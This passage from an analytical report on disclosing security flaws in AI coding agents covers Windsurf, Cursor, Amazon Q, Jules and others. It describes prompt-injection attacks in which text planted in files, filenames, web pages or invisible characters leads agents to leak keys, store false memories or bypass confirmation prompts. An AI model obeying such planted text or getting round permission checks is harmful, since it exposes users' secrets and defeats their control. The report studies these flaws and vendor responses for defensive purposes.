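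A clear scope doesn't predict the outcome much better. Google explains in more detail than most vendors which AI flaws it wants reported, yet it closed one of the Jules reports within two weeks. According to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Google closed it because the team was already tracking the flaw, which it classed as an "abuse risk", and did not answer questions about when it would be fixed. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also told Rehberger that it already knew about the Copilot flaw, but it told him which month the fix would come and kept to that date, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*.

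Google may still act on a report that it classes as an abuse risk. Tenable (2025), a security company, reported that Google's Gemini assistant could leak personal data. Google also classed that as an abuse risk, but it paid a bounty within six days and withdrew the vulnerable version of the model.

Reports outside the August series provide some of the best evidence for Rehberger's view that vendors were unsure. In May 2024 he showed OpenAI that planted text could add false memories to ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue. In June he showed that the false memories could be used to leak a user's conversations continuously, and OpenAI fixed that in September. Anthropic closed an earlier report about its computer-use feature as informative because its disclaimer already warned of the risk, according to his slides in Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025). TechRadar's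 *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reported that Anthropic first called a later data leak a "model safety issue" too, then accepted such leaks as in scope.

For a finder, the practical lesson is to show stolen data rather than odd behaviour, which is also what the written policies favour.

### The kind of flaw

Agents from seven of the ten vendors (ChatGPT, Jules, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Manus and Cline) could leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website. Rehberger considers this flaw one of the most common in AI applications and easy to fix, since the vendor can block images from unknown sites. Only Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, had clearly fixed it by the time he published. It did so "quickly", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. Cline had the same kind of flaw, so the kind of flaw cannot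 explain why Sourcegraph fixed it and Cline did not.

Claude Code, Copilot, Amazon Q, Kiro and Amp normally ask the user before running risky commands, but Rehberger found a way for planted text to bypass that step in each of them. The four companies that make these products all repaired the flaws. Google also repaired a flaw of this kind in its Gemini CLI coding tool, according to ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool*. Vendors may fix these flaws because a triager can point to a broken rule when a product fails to ask permission, and because the repair can be small. Amazon, for example, reclassified one command so that the agent would ask before using it.

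Devin's users, by contrast, pay for an agent that works alone with an open internet connection. Rehberger recommended blocking outside connections by default, which would make the agent safer but less useful. Vendors probably find that harder to accept than adding a missing confirmation box. Jules doesn't fit this pattern well, because it shows the user a plan to approve, and Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes files leaking before any plan appeared.

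OpenAI and Anthropic look like opposites in the table, but their positions are reversed for invisible text. Certain characters do not show on screen but still reach the model, which may follow them as instructions. Rehberger had reported this to all the major model makers, most of them at least 16 months earlier, and in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* he wrote that only OpenAI appeared to have dealt with it in the model or its interface. Google had accepted his report as a valid bug in February 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, but its models still followed such text 18 months later. As far as Rehberger knew, Anthropic did not intend to change its models, so Sourcegraph removed the characters in its own product.

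The flaws were not equally serious, but it is unclear from the scores how much they differed. Anthropic rated its leak 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high. MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), the CVE record for a similar leak that Rehberger found in the Cursor code editor, gives a score of 4.4, which counts as medium. Rehberger would rate most such leaks high. The difference may be due to the scoring as much as to the flaws, but a vendor that sees a medium score still has less reason to hurry.

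### Amazon's refusal to issue a CVE number

On 17 July, Amazon fixed the command flaw in its Amazon Q extension, which had been downloaded more than a million times, but didn't tell customers why they should update. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* says that Amazon asked Rehberger to wait four weeks so that it could assign a CVE number and publish jointly with him. The day before his post appeared, Amazon decided not to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger didn't understand this reason, since the attack began with a developer asking about a file.

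Rehberger had written in August that Amazon planned no advisory, but on 7 October Amazon issued a bulletin in which it cites his posts, lists the fixed versions and thanks him. Amazon describes the flaws as narrower than he does. It stresses that the user must have a chat open and deliberately access a malicious file, and it calls the leaked material "metadata", whereas Rehberger had demonstrated the theft of a secret key. The Kiro fix is also incomplete, because his attack worked in both of Kiro's modes but Amazon promises a confirmation step only in "Supervised" mode.

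Anthropic was also late with its public notice. It fixed Claude Code on 6 June, but the CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), did not appear until 16 August, five days after Rehberger's post. The delay did less harm than it might have because Claude Code updates itself.

### Repairs and replies after publication

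Rehberger meant publication to put pressure on vendors. The series website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), lists among its aims drawing attention to unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action". Some vendors knew his plans well in advance. He told OpenHands on 10 July, for example, that he would publish in August. Such a deadline may have sped up the fixes made in July and August, though probably not Anthropic's in early June. Others also contributed to GitHub's fix. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported the same flaw, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel.

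It is easier to link publication to a company's replies than to its repairs. OpenHands replied on the day of Rehberger's first post about it, though he thought an email he had sent the day before might have been the cause. Five days later the company published its own view in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025). Robert Brennan compared the danger to that of installing software packages from strangers, a risk that developers accept every day, and wrote that OpenHands had seen no real attack of this kind. He showed the agent refusing to send away a user's GitHub token, but called such refusals a "soft block". In Rehberger's test, the agent had also refused at first, but the token still ended up on his server. Brennan also described stronger controls, including limits on which sites an agent can reach, and admitted that small start-ups were unlikely to set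 them up.

Cline's silence apparently continued. Mindgard, a firm that sells security testing for AI, reported a different leak to Cline on 27 August, the day of Rehberger's post, and published its findings in November, according to its *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025). Cyber Security News relays Mindgard's complaint that Cline did not respond to repeated attempts to coordinate. Rehberger's manner or timing is less likely to have been the cause, since two finders wrote separately and got the same treatment.

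Cursor fixed the leak Rehberger had found, but another of the same type turned up in later versions. SentinelOne lists version 1.7 as the fix for the second leak. In November Google released Antigravity, a code editor built on code licensed from Windsurf. Rehberger tested it within days and, in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, described leaks he had reported to Windsurf in May. Google's newest model still followed instructions written in invisible text. Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes.

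Rehberger did not later update his posts on ChatGPT's chat history, Devin, OpenHands or Manus to report a fix. The vendors may have fixed the flaws since without telling him, just as Amazon fixed its product without telling its customers.

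## Windsurf, 2025: several researchers report and get no answer

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that reads a developer's project, edits files and fetches web pages. Between May and October 2025, Rehberger and three security companies (Tenable, HiddenLayer and OX Security) each reported flaws in it. Windsurf's security policy, dated 10 December 2024, gives an email address for reports, supports coordinated disclosure and offers safe harbour. Cognition still publishes the policy under the product's new name. An older security page, preserved in the policy archive ConductAtlas, also lists a penetration test that outside testers completed in February 2025.

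All four finders published their findings without a confirmed fix. By then, HiddenLayer and OX Security had received no reply, but Tenable had exchanged several messages with the company.

### What each finder reported

Rehberger's report of 30 May covered several flaws, which he later described in four posts. Text planted in a source file could make the agent send passwords and keys to an outside server by fetching a web page or loading an image. According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the agent also saved planted instructions to its long-term memory without asking, so a leak could continue in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* describes how the agent used outside tools without confirmation, and users had no setting to require it. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to such tools.) In Rehberger's demonstration, the agent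 copied a message from a private Slack channel into a public one.

He rated a fourth problem, invisible text, as less severe. Whether the agent obeyed the text depended on which model the user chose. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed it, while Windsurf's own model seemed to detect the characters but could not yet read them as instructions.

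Two of the companies found other ways to trigger the same leak. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes instructions planted in a file's name, and HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) describes instructions planted in a project's introductory notes. In both cases, as in Rehberger's report, the data left through the agent's web access. Asking the user before the agent contacts an unknown site and blocking images from such sites would probably have stopped most of these leaks. Rehberger recommended both changes, and Tenable suggested the first to Windsurf directly.

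HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, found a flaw that Rehberger's posts do not cover. Its *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025) describes how planted text made the agent read and overwrite a file outside the project, even though the user had turned off automatic execution and listed the file-writing tool as forbidden.

The severity scores are hard to compare. Tenable gave the leak it reported 4.6 out of 10, while HiddenLayer gave a very similar leak 7.5 and the file flaw 9.8. Some of the difference comes from using different versions of the scoring system. HiddenLayer also scored its flaws as needing no action from the user, whereas Tenable counted the developer opening the project and asking the agent for help. Tenable's assumption seems closer to how people use the product.

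OX Security reported a different kind of weakness, outdated software inside the product. Windsurf and its rival Cursor are modified copies of Microsoft's editor VS Code, which contains Chromium, the browser engine used in Google Chrome. OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork* found both products running Chromium versions six major releases behind the latest. Its *Forked and Forgotten* used one flaw, already fixed in Chromium, to crash the latest versions of both editors. The demonstration began with a link that gave Cursor a prompt to open the web page carrying the attack. OX counted at least 94 known flaws in the old engine and argued that attackers could use them to run code on developers' machines. But OX, which sells code-security tools, had tried only one of the 94 and had used it only to crash the editors.

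### Reports and replies during the sale of the company

Windsurf changed hands while these reports were open. OpenAI reportedly offered $3 billion for it in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025), but Windsurf licensed its technology to Google for $2.3 billion. Google also hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and several researchers. Google confirmed Mohan's move on 11 July, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. Three days later, Cognition announced that it would buy the rest of the business, where most of the 250 staff remained.

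Cognition soon cut 30 of those staff and offered the other 200 or so nine months' salary to leave, Mascarenhas and Huang reported in *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. They date the cuts to Friday, and Storyboard18's *After acquisition, Cognition hits reset at Windsurf with layoffs and buyout offers* (2025), published on Wednesday 6 August, places them in the previous week, so they happened on 1 August.

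| Date in 2025 | Reports and replies | The company |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Rehberger reports; Windsurf acknowledges this a few days later, then ignores his questions | |
| 11 July | | Google confirms hiring the chief executive |
| 14 July | | Cognition announces the purchase |
| 15 July | Tenable emails its report | |
| 23 July | Tenable writes again; Windsurf replies the same day | |
| 1 August | HiddenLayer emails its report | Cognition cuts 30 staff |
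| 11 August | Tenable asks for news | |
| 14 August | HiddenLayer sends a reminder and gets no reply | |
| 18 August | Windsurf tells Tenable that the flaw is in its queue | |
| 21 August | Rehberger publishes the first of four posts; Windsurf contacts him at about this time | |
| 4 September | Tenable asks for news | |
| 5 September | Windsurf says it is still thinking about a solution; Tenable suggests one | |
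| 18 September | HiddenLayer records that it still has no reply | |
| 2 and 9 October | Tenable warns that it will publish on 13 October; its log shows no reply | |
| 12 October | OX Security reports and gets no reply | |
| 14 October | Tenable publishes | |
| 17 October | HiddenLayer publishes | |

None of these sources shows that the upheaval caused the reports to go unanswered. Rehberger mentioned the departures in the same paragraph as his complaint, but he did not blame them. The sources also don't show whether the people who left had handled security reports.

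The dates only partly support the idea. HiddenLayer's email arrived on the day of the job cuts and never got an answer, which is suggestive. But Rehberger's report was already six weeks old when Mohan left. Rehberger does not date his follow-up questions, so it is unclear how many Windsurf had ignored by then. The takeover talks may have distracted managers that spring, though that is a guess. Tenable also got its first reply nine days after Cognition's announcement, so somebody was reading the mail soon after the sale.

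The silence in October is harder to attribute to the sale, which had happened three months earlier. Cognition had also stopped answering Rehberger about Devin before it owned Windsurf, so the new owner may have been slow to handle reports, like the previous one.

Tenable's log also records a smaller problem, which might have led a less patient finder to give up. On 23 July, Windsurf asked Tenable to resubmit the report through HackerOne, although its written policy is for finders to report by email. Tenable replied that it was unable to use HackerOne (the log doesn't record why), and Windsurf agreed to continue by email.

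### What Windsurf said and what it repaired

Windsurf responded quickly once Rehberger published his findings. In his second post, dated 22 August, he wrote that the company had contacted him the day before, and he later added that the message came from the chief executive. Windsurf told him it was working on fixes but gave no date. He promised to publish the missing details once Windsurf fixed the leaks, and his posts still leave them out.

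Windsurf told Tenable that it considered the flaw "somewhat mitigated" by a VS Code feature that asks users whether they trust a folder's authors before opening it. Tenable objected that users who answer no lose the AI chat, which is the reason for using Windsurf. Developers routinely open other people's code, so the question leaves the decision to the person least able to judge what is hidden in the files.

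There is little evidence of repairs. The public entry for the file flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-62353* (2025), lists no solution or workaround from the vendor. It also covers all versions, while HiddenLayer's advisory covers "1.12.12 and older". Version 1.12.12 was probably just the latest that HiddenLayer had tested, though the wording could also mean that the next version fixed the problem. Adaptiva's *Windsurf x64 Version 1.9577.43* (2026), a collection of Windsurf's release notes, dates 1.12.12 to 29 September and the next version it lists to 10 October. The October notes mention stability improvements but no security repair.

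The other notes in that collection, which run to March 2026 with some gaps, do not name the reported flaws either. Vendors sometimes fix flaws without saying so, as Amazon did with its coding agent, so the notes cannot show whether these flaws were fixed.

The evidence on the outdated browser engine is slightly better. *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025), by the security consultancy Komodo Research, reported that Windsurf's notes for 17 to 22 October listed newer versions of the software Windsurf depends on. Komodo did not say which Chromium version that meant or test whether OX's attack still worked.

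Prompt injection was still a problem in 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-30615* describes a newer flaw, in which text planted on a web page could make Windsurf connect to a malicious tool and run an attacker's commands without further action by the user.

Cognition renamed the product Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026, according to its *Devin Desktop FAQ*. Notes for the product's pre-release versions (Cognition, 2026) suggest that some of the missing controls now exist. On 17 October 2026 the company fixed the "Allow" and "Reject" controls for outside tools that need approval. On 28 October it fixed them for some other requests, including web fetches, which now show the buttons "consistently". That is close to what Tenable had proposed 13 months earlier. Two updates in November added Chromium security fixes. The notes do not mention the 2025 reports. They also don't show when the company first added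 the buttons, since the wording implies that they already appeared some of the time.

### How long finders wait for a silent vendor

A researcher who sets a deadline at the start gives the vendor a date to plan for and doesn't have to decide each week whether to keep waiting. The published rules differ mainly in how long the deadline is and what counts as no response.

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* normally allows vendors 60 days before publication, and may allow 30 more if, for example, the vendor is in active contact and about to release a fix. A vendor that does not acknowledge the report within 15 days counts as non-responsive, and HiddenLayer then publishes after 45 days. HiddenLayer asks for longer notice, at least 90 days, from people who find flaws in its own products.

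CERT/CC's limit is also 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If they release a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. Tenable's planned disclosure date for Windsurf, 13 October, was 90 days after its first email.

OpenAI took a different approach in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that its staff and AI tools find in other organisations' software. The company does not "commit to strict publication timelines". It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if the vendor is unreachable, does not respond or has not acted "with appropriate diligence". It may instead take the report to a coordinator or a government agency. Without strict timelines, OpenAI can allow more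 time for a difficult repair, but vendors cannot tell from the policy when their time will run out, and outsiders have no date against which to check OpenAI's conduct.

The next table applies HiddenLayer's 60-day rule and a 90-day limit to the Windsurf reports. Both periods start on the date of each report, although HiddenLayer's can start earlier, when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw.

| Finder | Reported | HiddenLayer's rule | 90 days | Actual publication |
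|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | 30 May | 29 July | 28 August | 21 August |
| Tenable | 15 July | 13 September | 13 October | 14 October |
| HiddenLayer | 1 August | 15 September | 30 October | 17 October |
| OX Security | 12 October | 26 November | 10 January 2026 | By 23 October |

HiddenLayer published on day 77, a month after its policy's deadline for a vendor that doesn't respond, and its advisories do not explain why it waited. Even if the policy's 45 days start only after the first 15 have passed, the deadline would have been 30 September, still before it published.

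Rehberger's case shows a weakness in HiddenLayer's 15-day test. Windsurf acknowledged his report within days and then ignored everything else he sent, yet under that test it would have counted as responsive and been allowed the full 60 days. An automatic receipt could have the same effect. A rule that also included a time limit for answering the finder's latest question would be harder to satisfy with one email.

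OX Security waited at most 11 days before its findings became public, as Orman (2025) had covered them by 23 October in *Cursor, Windsurf IDEs riddled with 94+ n-day Chromium vulnerabilities*. The short wait is easier to defend than it would be for a new flaw, because Chromium's developers had already published these flaws and attackers could look them up. Cursor replied to OX in that time, so the wait was long enough for an answer, even if it was too short for a repair.

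Cognition's current rules conflict with all of these deadlines. In *Security*, updated in May 2026, Cognition directs finders to HackerOne and promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours, which would be a clear improvement on 2025. It also asks finders not to publish until it has resolved the flaw, and sets no limit on how long that may take. The old Windsurf policy still lists a separate email address, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a different Cognition address on another company page in June, so there are three reporting channels to monitor.

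### Whether long embargoes still protect users

In spring 2026, open-source maintainers argued on the oss-security mailing list that AI had made embargoes much less useful. Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to his team while the first reports were still under embargo.

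In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) drew the strongest conclusion, that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with an AI model and develop the fix in public. Bachmeyer reasoned that someone else with a similar model may already have found the same flaw, and that working in secret can delay the fix.

The Windsurf reports support the first part of this argument. Tenable reported the web leak 46 days after Rehberger did, and HiddenLayer reported it 63 days after him, both before he had published anything about Windsurf. Since three finders reported the leak to the vendor, it is quite likely that others knew about it and didn't report it.

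It is less clear that AI tools were the reason. None of the three accounts mentions using a language model to search for the flaw. The finders seem to have been trying familiar attacks on a new product. Rehberger had found a similar image leak in GitHub Copilot the year before, and HiddenLayer adapted a trick it had already used against Cursor. A shared list of standard tests can lead several people to the same flaw, just as a shared model can. Either way, the vendor's flaw will not stay secret for long.

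Google's Antigravity editor, which uses licensed Windsurf code, is a weaker example of parallel discovery. According to Embrace The Red, another finder, known as p1njc70r, reported the image leak there at about the same time as Rehberger. But by November the Windsurf flaws had been public for three months, so anyone could have looked for them. Willison (2025) relays a finder's complaint that Google had classed a report of this kind as intended behaviour.

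The second part of Bachmeyer's argument applies less easily to Windsurf. Outsiders can help repair an open-source program once they know about a flaw, but only the company's own staff could repair Windsurf. Nothing in the finders' accounts suggests that secrecy was hindering them.

The main objection on the mailing list came from ROI AI, writing from a sales address. As quoted by Bachmeyer, ROI AI argued that publishing reports adds time pressure and "enable[s] attackers", while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace. ROI AI also doubted that duplicates were common, having sent about a dozen reports to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects now discard AI-written reports without answering, so the lack of a reply doesn't show whether a report was a duplicate. He suspected that he was arguing with a machine promoting a product.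 The point about attackers is still a good one, and CERT/CC has long said much the same.

Rehberger withheld his attack text because the flaws were still open. Tenable published a complete working example of the web leak 54 days after his first post, and HiddenLayer published its own three days later. Neither knew of a fix, and anyone could copy the examples. None of the finders reports a real attack on Windsurf users, and on the day it appeared, the CVE record for the file flaw listed a demonstration but no known attacks. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer whose keys leaked this way might never find out how.

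Parallel discovery is therefore a better reason to warn users early than to publish everything at once. Rehberger's posts told users to check the agent's stored memories and switch off risky tools, which he could have done without publishing the attack text. Under CERT/CC's 45-day limit, he could have given this advice on 14 July, the day before Tenable first wrote to Windsurf. An early warning would have helped less with the flaws OX Security found, because OX told affected users they could do nothing until the vendor updated its browser engine.

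## Cursor, 2025–2026: a report lost, closed and left unrepaired

Windsurf's rival Cursor had a published security address and a bug bounty, yet one serious report went unanswered for most of seven months. On Windows, opening a folder in Cursor could run a program planted in it, with the user's own access to source code, login keys and cloud accounts. Mindgard, whose report to Cline had also gone unanswered, reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. It published the details 211 days later, on 14 July 2026, when it still knew of no fix.

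The flaw did not involve a language model, so a triager could reproduce it by opening a folder. The usual difficulties with AI flaws therefore don't explain the delay. Neither does the lack of rules on AI in Cursor's policy, which puts it among the vendors Piao and colleagues call "silent".

### An invitation that never arrived

The dates come mainly from Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard emailed the address in Cursor's security.txt file on the day he found the flaw, and asked three days later whether the message had arrived. Nobody answered either email. Portnoy was experienced in disclosure, having run the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, according to The Hacker News (2026).

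On 13 January he asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor, and somebody mentioned the company's chief information security officer in the comments. Two days later, the security chief replied to the original email. An automation that should have invited Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme on HackerOne had failed, so the security chief sent an invitation by hand. Mindgard submitted the report again that day, 31 days after its first email.

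Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days, which would have given it until 22 December to acknowledge Mindgard's. The promise was on the page by June 2026, but Cursor may have added it after Mindgard first wrote.

The page gives an email address and doesn't mention the bounty. A finder who writes to that address can't know that nobody will act on the report until an invitation arrives. The finder has no case number to quote, and HackerOne can't follow up on a report it never received. The vendor's staff may not notice either, because a report that isn't in the queue can't show up as overdue. Mindgard got its invitation because a stranger on LinkedIn knew whom to mention.

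Mindgard also couldn't read the programme's rules until it was invited, so it learned that its report might be out of scope only after waiting a month to submit it. If the scope had been public, Mindgard could have argued the point in its first email or gone to a coordinator such as CERT/CC in December.

Keeping a bounty private reduces the number of reports a vendor receives, because a few invited finders send fewer than the general public would. But a vendor with a private bounty can still publish a way for everyone else to report flaws. Cursor could have replied to each emailed report with a case number and had an employee read any report that the automation failed to forward. Cognition avoids the problem of a hidden reporting route by publishing the address of its HackerOne page.

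Some people had trouble even finding the email address. In the Cursor forum thread *Where do I report a vulnerability?*, Ismael asked for an email address or bounty platform. A second person asked whether an answer had come, and a reply directed them to Cursor's GitHub project page.

### Closure, reopening and silence

A triager closed the report as "informative" and out of scope after it had been in the programme for one day. Mindgard doesn't say whether the triager worked for Cursor or HackerOne. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day, 16 January. On 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had received the details.

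Mindgard asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote directly to the security chief on 17 March. Cursor answered none of these messages. HackerOne said on 18 March that it had contacted Cursor, and on 1 April that it had heard nothing back. HackerOne could check the flaw and send reminders, but it could not repair the product or make Cursor reply.

Cursor was responding to other researchers' reports. On 13 February it published an advisory for a flaw that it had fixed in version 2.5 after a report from Novee, another security company. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* describes the two companies working together on the repair. Novee withheld the details until 28 April. The Hacker News counted 33 advisories from Cursor by 15 July, two of them published on the same day as Mindgard's post.

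Cursor's security staff were evidently able to repair flaws and publish notices. Mindgard wondered whether AI-generated reports had overwhelmed bounty programmes, or whether the sale of the company had distracted Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in June, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. That was about five months after HackerOne delivered the report, so the sale is a poor explanation for the silence in February. Cursor has given neither reason. Its later statement suggests that someone ruled the report out of scope without Mindgard being told.

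Mindgard could have handled parts of this better too. Its timeline shows no deadline at the start and no messages between 1 April and 1 June, when Mindgard told HackerOne it intended to publish. HackerOne sent guidance on disclosure two days later. The timeline doesn't record a final warning sent directly to Cursor, whereas Tenable had given Windsurf an exact date. A 90-day limit would have ended on 15 March, so users could have protected themselves four months earlier.

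By July there was little to gain from publishing only part of the finding. The flaw was so simple that attackers could have learned what to do from any useful warning to users. Cymulate, a security-testing company, had already published similar flaws in several AI tools, including Cursor's command-line tool, on 4 June. Mindgard's post included advice for users, such as opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine.

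### Cursor's defence and Mindgard's reply

Rudra (2026) reported in *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* that Cursor first told the news site Dark Reading "we are addressing this". Cursor gave its full position on 15 July in a forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026).

The company had reviewed the report and found it outside the scope of its bounty. It cited a "shared responsibility model", under which customers decide which projects, prompts, outside tools and other material to bring into the editor, and Cursor supplies controls to help them. The bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on hostile material already being in the editor.

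Cursor also argued that the practical risk was small. The flaw affected only Windows, and only when the user opened a folder containing a hostile program with a specific name in a specific location. Customers who expected to handle hostile projects could turn on Workspace Trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode that Cursor says stops code in them from running automatically. An organisation could enforce this setting on all its computers. But Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and took responsibility for that.

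The argument about shared responsibility has some merit when a developer builds or tests a stranger's project, because doing so runs the stranger's code and no editor can make that safe. The argument is much weaker when the developer has only opened a folder. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that customers can share responsibility only for decisions the software lets them see. Cursor gave no warning and asked for no permission. Developers also open unfamiliar projects to find out whether they are safe.

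The preconditions limit who is at risk, but they don't make an attack much harder. Mac and Linux users were safe. On Windows, the attacker chooses what to put in the project and what to call it, so the exact name requirement is hardly an obstacle. The attacker still has to get somebody to open the project, but that is a weak limit for a product whose users download other people's code every day.

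Workspace Trust is off by default in Cursor, as Mindgard pointed out from Cursor's documentation. SecurityBuzz's *New Vulnerability Exposes Developers to Silent Code Execution* covers an earlier finding by Oasis Security that this default let a planted file run code as soon as a user opened a project. Even with the setting on, users lose the AI features unless they mark a folder as trusted, which returns them to the normal mode. Tenable had also objected to the loss of AI features in response to Windsurf's defence.

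It is also unclear whether Workspace Trust would have stopped this flaw. Mindgard did not test this, and Cursor did not show that it would. The Hacker News noted that this depends on whether Cursor looked for the program before or after it checked for trust. Cymulate found that GitHub's Copilot command-line tool had the order wrong and ran a planted program before asking the user about trust.

Mindgard's other main argument was that developers of similar tools had treated this kind of flaw as their own to fix. Its examples include Git Credential Manager Core, which stores login details, and Git LFS, which handles large files. The standard remedy is to run a program only from a trusted location and never from the folder the user has just opened. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told The Hacker News that VS Code, on which Cursor is based, did not have the flaw, which would mean that Cursor's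 developers introduced it.

Cursor's own record may be the best evidence against its position. It treated two other flaws as vulnerabilities even though both began with a developer choosing to download a hostile project. Cursor repaired the one Novee found and published an advisory. The earlier one, CVE-2025-64109, had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

### Payment and repair

Cursor's forum post says what the company will pay for, but the original version did not say whether it would repair the flaw, so customers had to guess. Many readers inferred an answer from the statement about payment. The Stack reported in its headline that Cursor disclaimed responsibility for the bug, and Mindgard understood the company to mean that the flaw fell entirely outside its security duties. Both readings went further than Cursor's wording.

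A vendor may decline to pay for reports of a certain kind of flaw because it is easy to find, because it is already known, or because the money would do more good elsewhere. None of those reasons makes the flaw less dangerous to customers. Mindgard accepts that vendors may set their own reward rules but rightly argues that customer security is a separate engineering question. The case for a repair depends on what could happen to users, who never agreed to the bounty's scope and, in a private programme, cannot read it. In the EU, the law may also require a repair.

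Mindgard sent its report to Cursor's ordinary security address, not to the bounty programme. Cursor moved the report into the programme and then closed it under the programme's rules. A vendor that sends all reports through one bounty queue needs its triagers to decide separately whether to pay for a report and whether to fix the flaw, and to pass an ineligible report on to engineers if the flaw is real.

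Several reports from 2026 show that the two decisions are only loosely connected. In each case, a malicious project could make the tool run an attacker's program or commands. The last row comes from *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026), and the others come mainly from The Hacker News and Cursor.

| Product | Finder | Decision on the report | Repair |
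|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor editor | Novee | Accepted; advisory published | February 2026 |
| Cursor editor | Mindgard | Out of scope | Confirmed in August 2026 |
| Cursor command-line tool | Cymulate | Closed as informative after eight days | None by 4 June |
| GitHub Copilot command-line tool | Cymulate | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity | None by 4 June |
| Google Gemini command-line tool | Cymulate | Accepted as valid | None by 4 June |
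| OpenAI Codex desktop app | Cymulate | Closed as not applicable | None by 4 June |
| Cursor command-line tool | Manifold Security | Closed as informative | Three days after the report, in part |

GitHub paid for the report of a flaw but had not repaired it when Cymulate published. OpenAI rejected Cymulate's report, saying that an attacker who could replace the program must already control the computer. The Hacker News pointed out that Cymulate had described a different situation.

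On 20 July, Manifold reported through HackerOne that Cursor let a downloaded project run commands before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor had promised five days earlier to improve its process. It released a version that asked first on 23 July, and six days later closed the report as "informative", which Mascellino says means no security impact.

According to Manifold, Cursor said it closed the report because the attack required the user to download or open a hostile project, and because the report had not shown a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold answered that downloading projects is what the product is for, and that exploiting CVE-2025-64109 had required the same thing. It also said that part of the flaw remained, because the affected commands still ran outside the protected area meant to contain them. Cursor had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions about the closure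 when Mascellino's article appeared.

Manifold fared better than Mindgard, since it got a quick repair and an explanation. Cursor's customers gained less from the decision, because Cursor fixed the flaw silently, with no advisory and no entry in its July release notes. Closing a report this way also makes a bounty programme's statistics misleading, because the programme counts the report as having no security impact even though engineers changed the product in response.

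### The CVE record and the date of the repair

Cursor did not issue a CVE number for the flaw Mindgard reported. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CVE Numbering Authority, reserved one the day after Mindgard published, then released the record on 17 July. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-63093, credits Mindgard and gives the flaw a high score of 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. CISA added a note on 17 July that listed a public demonstration but no known attacks. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeated the description and scores in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026).

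In August Cursor updated its forum post to say that the editor itself now finds the Git program and refuses to run a copy from the open folder, essentially the remedy Mindgard had described. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later, but did not say whether that was the first version with the fix or when the fix came out.

Published accounts conflict on when Cursor patched the flaw. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, wrote that Cursor had patched it shortly before Mindgard's post. A customer on Cursor's forum cited press reports that quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying it was "addressed on July 13, 2026". These accounts are hard to reconcile with the company's statement to Dark Reading that it was still addressing the problem, or with its post of 15 July, which does not mention a repair. Cursor may have changed the code on 13 July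 but shipped the change to users in a later release.

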